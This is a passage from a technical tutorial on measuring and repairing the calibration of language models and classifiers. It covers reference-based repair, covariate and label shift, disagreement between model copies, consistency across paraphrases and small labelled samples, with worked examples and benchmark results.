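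The projection roughly halved Llama's ECE on all three benchmarks, but DACA reduced it much further on the two MMLU benchmarks. On MMLU-Redux, the repaired model's ECE is 0.134 under every binning scheme. This suggests the model is still overconfident at almost every confidence level, with a mean confidence of about 84% and an accuracy of 71%.

Kong and colleagues attribute this result to the base model's many low-confidence reports. A small example shows how such reports can limit the repair. Suppose the base model reports "A, 40%" on 100 questions. The primary reports "A, 96%" on 50 of them and "B, 96%" on the other 50, and it gives neither report on any other question.

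If the base model is calibrated, A is correct on 40 of the 100 questions and B on at most 40. The primary could answer A on all the questions where A is correct and B on all those where B is correct, so it could be right on as many as 80. The projection therefore lowers its confidence only to 80%, even if it is right on 55.

The problem arises because models tend to disagree more often when the base model's confidence is low. Low confidence alone isn't enough to cause it. If the primary had answered A on all 100 questions, the repair would have lowered its confidence to 40%.

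DACA could lower Llama's confidence further because it doesn't need a contradiction to do so.

### Ministral on CommonsenseQA

On CommonsenseQA, the projection reduced Ministral's ECE from 0.169 to 0.057, well below the reference's own 0.135.

The theory for imperfect references doesn't guarantee this improvement, according to a rough calculation with its yes/no version. With a reference error of 0.135, even the sharper linear bound guarantees an improvement only if the repair changes the primary's confidences by more than 27 points on average. Judging from the ECE before and after, the repair lowered them by at most about 23 points on average.

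One plausible explanation is that the reference's errors happened to help. If the primary is overconfident throughout, its mean confidence is about 92%. Averaging the two models' confidences gives an ECE of only 0.023, so the averaged confidences must have a mean close to the primary's accuracy of 75%. The base model's mean confidence must then be about 58%, well below its own accuracy of 70%.

The primary is overconfident and the base model is underconfident. The projection moves the primary towards the base model only far enough to remove the contradiction, which here seems to have left the confidences close to the true frequencies. With an overconfident reference, the contradiction would have been smaller, so the projection would have corrected less.

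DACA left ECE almost unchanged, at 0.167, and slightly worsened the Brier score. It probably replaced the primary model's overconfidence with underconfidence by fitting the temperature to the base model's low confidences.

The temperature fitted with 9,741 labels also did poorly, with an ECE of 0.111. Isotonic regression reached 0.034 with the same labels, so a single temperature was too restrictive for this model.

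### How far the results extend

All three primaries are small models, and all the questions are multiple choice. The projection might behave differently with a larger model, for instance because a more accurate primary disagrees with its base model in different ways. Luo and colleagues tested DACA on larger models, but we can't infer from their results how well the projection would do there.

Only the primary wrote out its reasoning before answering. The repair is still valid, because the projection can compare any two sets of reports. But reasoning before answering can cause overconfidence, so we can't attribute all of the primary's overconfidence to instruction tuning. A primary that answered directly might have needed less repair, although it might also have been less accurate.

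The comparison between methods comes from one group, which adapted the other methods to work with an answer and its confidence. Its versions of DACA and temperature scaling apply the temperature to the log-odds that the chosen answer is right, so they can't lower a confidence from above 50% to below it. That would be possible if the temperature applied to the scores of all four or five options. This limit may have put both methods at a disadvantage on difficult questions.

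Kong and colleagues' results for DACA can be compared with at least one outside result. Luo and colleagues' original version reduced Qwen3 8B's ECE on MMLU from 0.164 to 0.084, and Kong and colleagues reduced it from 0.149 to 0.090 with their adaptation. The two groups fitted temperatures differently, but the similar results suggest that the adaptation didn't greatly weaken DACA in this case.

No one appears to have independently replicated the projection's results yet, or published a test on larger models. A replication should be easy, since the code is public and needs little computing time. It could also refit the maps on different unlabelled samples to show how much they vary by chance.

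## Checking calibration when no trusted reference exists

The methods so far require a second predictor that we have reason to trust, but often none is available. A company may sell a language model without releasing its base version, and a hospital may have only one model for a disease. We can't tell whether a model is calibrated from its predictions alone, so we need another source of information about outcomes. Old labels, extra copies of the model and logical links between questions can all help, but each requires its own assumption.

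### Old labels when the mix of inputs has changed

In the first section's example, a hospital with labelled cases passes its diagnostic model to a second hospital that has none. How we can use the first hospital's labels depends on what is the same at both hospitals.

Under "covariate shift", the mix of patients differs, but patients with the same features are equally likely to be ill. We can then weight each old case by

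w(x) = (share of patients like x at the second hospital) / (share at the first)

and measure calibration with the weighted labels. For example, suppose that half of the patients with a 70% report at the first hospital are young and half are elderly, and that 60% of the young and 80% of the elderly are ill. The report is then correct on average. At the second hospital, only 20% of the patients with this report are young. Within this group, the weights are 0.4 for the young and 1.6 for the elderly, so the estimated frequency is

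0.5 · 0.4 · 60% + 0.5 · 1.6 · 80% = 76%

and the model's report is 6 points too low.

With images or long texts, we can't count similar inputs like this. A common solution is to train a classifier to predict which of two equally large samples an input came from. If the classifier gives a probability c that the input came from the new sample, the weight is c/(1 − c). These probabilities must be calibrated too, but we can check them because we know which sample each input came from.

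Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, proposed weighting of this kind and showed why it is needed. Ordinary temperature scaling failed to calibrate an image classifier in a new domain, even though the classifier had been adapted to that domain during training. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) also addresses this setting and notes that some earlier approaches needed labels from the new domain.

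Weighting works poorly if the two populations differ too much. Suppose 5% of the first hospital's patients are elderly, compared with 80% of the second's. Of 1,000 old labels, the 50 from elderly patients then carry 80% of the weight. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the whole set is equivalent to about 78 labels from the second hospital. If the first hospital had no elderly patients, weighting could not correct for their absence.

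### Old labels when the outcome has become more or less common

Under "label shift", the illness becomes more or less common, but ill patients look the same as before, and so do healthy ones. This is plausible when the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), for example, relies on this assumption.

By Bayes' rule, we correct each reported probability by multiplying its odds by the new odds of the illness and dividing by the old odds. If half of the patients used to be ill and now 20% are, this divides the odds by 4, so 80% becomes 50%. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) uses an example with the same class shares, in which even the best possible classifier for the old population needs correcting for the new one. A model that was already miscalibrated also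 needs recalibrating. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) shows that the best correction first recalibrates the model for the old population and then adjusts for the shift.

We don't know the new frequency of the illness, but we can estimate it. Suppose half of the first hospital's patients were ill, and the model reported 80% for 80% of the ill patients and 20% of the healthy ones. It reported 20% for everyone else, so it was calibrated. At the second hospital, 32% of patients get the 80% report. If a share π of them are ill, then

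0.8 · π + 0.2 · (1 − π) = 0.32

which gives π = 0.2.

This calculation works even if the model is miscalibrated. Another popular method chooses the π that makes the new reports most probable, but it needs calibrated reports. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) shows why with a small example. In a numerical version of it, the model reports a 90% or 10% chance of illness but is right for only 80% of ill patients and 80% of healthy ones. If the share of ill patients rises from 50% to 80%, the method estimates only 72.5%. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, therefore recalibrate the model on the old labels first.

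Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*, use the estimated shares to measure calibration. For a yes/no event, the estimated frequency behind a report b is

w · (share of all old cases with report b and a "yes" outcome) / (share of all new cases with report b)

where w is the new frequency of "yes" divided by the old one. In our example, w is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4:

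| Report | Old cases that are ill and have this report | New cases with this report | Estimated frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 32% | 50% | 0.30 |
| 20% | 10% | 68% | 6% | 0.14 |

Weighting the gaps by the new cases gives a calibration error of 0.19, although the model was perfectly calibrated at the first hospital.

Popordanoska and colleagues tested their estimator on small language models that predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews. Their measure uses squared gaps and multiplies the result by 100, so these figures aren't comparable with the ECEs in earlier sections:

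| Model | Old reviews | New reviews, measured with labels | New reviews, estimated without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.92 | 2.27 | 2.02 |
| DistilRoBERTa | 1.71 | 3.50 | 3.36 |
| BERT | 0.29 | 1.25 | 1.06 |
| DistilBERT | 2.37 | 4.37 | 4.41 |

The estimates are much closer to the true values than the errors on the old reviews. But the test was favourable, because the new sample was a subset of similar reviews chosen to make all five ratings equally common, which guaranteed that the label-shift assumption held. In another experiment, Popordanoska and colleagues found that the weights were unreliable when a class had fewer than 20 old labels.

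### When both have changed

The second hospital's data also fit covariate shift. If the two reports capture everything relevant about the patients, then under covariate shift 80% of patients with the 80% report are still ill, as are 20% of those with the 20% report. The model is then perfectly calibrated, and 39% of the patients are ill instead of 20%. So the same data give a calibration error of 0 under one assumption and 0.19 under the other.

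If both the mix of patients and the relation between features and illness have changed, the true frequency behind either report could be anything.

Unlabelled data can sometimes show that the label shift assumption is false. In our example, the model reported 80% for 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, so under label shift it must report 80% for between 20% and 80% of new patients. If it does so for 90% of them, the assumption is false. This check doesn't work for covariate shift, because that assumption allows any change in the mix of patients.

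### Disagreement between copies of a model

Without any labels for the new cases, we can still train the same model several times and compare the copies. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that two copies of an image classifier disagree with each other about as often as each is wrong. These are their averages for networks trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes:

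| What differed between the copies | Error rate | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training images only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

This is surprising, because copies that made identical mistakes would never disagree. Jiang and colleagues explain it by the calibration of the ensemble, which is the collection of all copies that training could produce. For a yes/no question, the ensemble's report is q, the share of copies that answer "yes".

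Consider all the cases with the same q. Two randomly chosen copies disagree if one answers "yes" and the other "no", which has a probability of

q · (1 − q) + (1 − q) · q = 2q(1 − q)

Now let r be the share of these cases where the right answer is "yes". A random copy is wrong with probability 1 − q when the answer is "yes" and q when it is "no", so its error rate is

r · (1 − q) + (1 − r) · q

If the ensemble is calibrated, r equals q and the error rate is also 2q(1 − q). Averaging over all values of q gives the equality.

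If the ensemble isn't calibrated, the error rate exceeds the disagreement rate by (q − r)(2q − 1). For example, if 80% of copies answer "yes" (q = 0.8) but "yes" is right only 60% of the time (r = 0.6), the copies disagree on 32% of these cases and are wrong on 44%.

We can use an estimated error rate as a rough calibration check. Suppose two copies each have an average confidence of 95% but disagree on 20% of cases. If the ensemble is calibrated, we would expect their accuracy to be about 80%, which makes them overconfident by about 15 points. Even without that assumption, they can't both be calibrated. At least one copy is wrong whenever they disagree, so their error rates add up to at least 20% and their average accuracy is at most 90%. This is the earlier contradiction test applied to the two copies.

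### Why the disagreement argument is circular

*A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) objects that the argument assumes the calibration we want to check. The disagreement rate 2q(1 − q) is the error rate we would expect if the ensemble's probabilities were correct. It depends only on those probabilities, so it would be the same however wrong they were.

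Jiang and colleagues prove that the difference between the two rates can't exceed a calibration error they define over all classes. But computing this error requires labels, which they acknowledge would defeat the purpose. They suggest we may be able to assume calibration when new cases resemble the training data.

Kirsch and Gal trained 25 copies of a network on CIFAR-10 and measured their calibration on new CIFAR-10 images and on CINIC-10, which adds images of the same classes from another source. On both test sets, calibration got worse as they included cases where the copies disagreed more, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. The assumption that the model is calibrated is therefore least reliable on unfamiliar or difficult cases, where an estimate of the error would be most useful.

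The equality sometimes holds under shift. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one of four kinds of image (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) and tested them on the others. For networks pretrained on a large image collection, the equality held approximately in all but three combinations, such as training on photographs and testing on sketches. But without labels, we wouldn't know which combinations were the exceptions.

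The same equality holds for two answers sampled from a single language model if the model's sampling probabilities are calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models usually aren't calibrated in this sense. An overconfident model tends to repeat its wrong answers, so disagreement between its answers would underestimate its error rate.

### Consistency between related answers

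If a model gives different probabilities to the same claim in different wordings, we can correct it with the projection of Mohri and colleagues described earlier, which needs no old labels or extra copies.

For a yes/no claim and the Brier score, this means averaging. Let p₁ and p₂ be the reports for two wordings that occur in shares λ and 1 − λ. The corrected report for both is λp₁ + (1 − λ)p₂, and the average Brier score falls by

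λ(1 − λ)(p₁ − p₂)²

If the model reports 90% for one wording and 60% for another, and both are equally common, the correction changes both to 75% and lowers the score by 0.0225. (For log loss, we average the log-odds instead, which gives 79%.)

The guarantee holds for any true probability, as long as it is the same for both wordings. If claims of this kind are true only 20% of the time, the Brier score still falls by 0.0225, but the corrected report is 55 points too high. A model that reports 99% for a false claim in every wording is consistent, so this method wouldn't change its report.

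Consistency can even make calibration worse. Suppose one wording produces the first section's perfect rain forecasts of 100% and 0%, and another always produces 50%. As we saw, both sets of forecasts are calibrated but their average isn't. Averaging the forecasts to make the model consistent therefore lowers the Brier score from 0.125 to 0.0625 but raises the calibration error from 0 to 0.25.

Two wordings may also differ slightly in meaning, for example because a paraphrase drops a qualification. Mohri and colleagues show that the correction still helps if the true probabilities for the two wordings are close enough. In the example with 90% and 60%, averaging makes the predictions worse if the first wording is more than 15 points more likely to be true than the second. That threshold is half the gap between the reports.

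Their results are theoretical, and they leave benchmark tests to later work. Their general bound for a finite sample of questions includes a term that doesn't shrink as the sample grows, but a stronger assumption about the loss gives a simpler guarantee.

### What a few hundred labels can settle

All of these assumptions concern outcomes we haven't seen. If we can label a random sample of the new cases, we can check the model directly and need to assume only that the labels are correct.

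Fifty labels would almost always resolve the hospital example, which no amount of unlabelled data could do. Among patients with a reported probability of 80%, label shift implies that 50% are ill and covariate shift implies that 80% are. With 50 labels from this group, the standard error of the illness rate is at most about 7 points, so we could easily tell the two apart.

A few hundred labels can also prove that a model is miscalibrated, without any bins. Gopalan and Hu show that ECE without bins equals the largest possible average of

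b(q) · (y − q)

over all functions b with values between −1 and 1. Any b that we choose before seeing the labels therefore gives a lower bound on ECE. To look for overconfidence in a model's answers, we can set b to −1 everywhere, which gives average confidence minus accuracy.

The standard error of the average difference between confidence and correctness is at most √(B/n), where B is the Brier score and n is the number of labels. With 300 labels and a Brier score of 0.18, it is at most about 2.4 percentage points. If average confidence exceeds accuracy by 8 points in the sample, the 95% interval for the true difference is about 3 to 13 points. The model is almost certainly overconfident, and its ECE is probably at least 0.03.

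Showing that a model is well calibrated is much harder, because errors can cancel in an average and even a perfectly calibrated model usually has a positive ECE in a small sample. To see whether a measured ECE could be due to chance, we can repeatedly simulate outcomes from the model's reported probabilities and compute the ECE each time. The measured ECE is good evidence of miscalibration only if it is higher than nearly all of the simulated values.

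You also learn little about calibration in small groups from a few hundred labels. If 5% of patients have a rare condition, a random sample of 300 contains about 15 of them, so an observed frequency near 50% in that group has a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

A small sample may be enough to repair calibration if we fit only one number, as Luo and colleagues showed by fitting temperatures with labels.

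### Which assumption fits which situation

The choice depends mainly on what information we have and what has changed since anyone last collected labels:

| Situation | What we must assume | When to distrust the result |
|---|---|---|
| We have old labels, and the mix of inputs has changed | The same input has the same chance of each outcome as before | A few old cases carry most of the weight |
| We have old labels, and the outcome has become more or less common | Cases with the same outcome look the same as before | No frequency of the outcome can explain the new reports |
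| We can train several copies, and new cases resemble the training data | The ensemble is calibrated on the new cases | The copies disagree much more than they did on familiar data |
| We can ask equivalent questions in several ways | All the wordings have the same true probability | The wordings differ in meaning, or the model repeats the same error in all of them |
| We can label a random sample of new cases | The labels are correct | The sample is too small for the errors or groups that matter |

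If we have old labels but don't know what has changed, we can estimate the calibration error twice, once assuming covariate shift and once assuming label shift. New labels are most useful where the two estimates differ most. In the hospital example, they differ by 30 points for patients with the 80% report and by 14 points for those with the 20% report, so we should start by labelling the first group.
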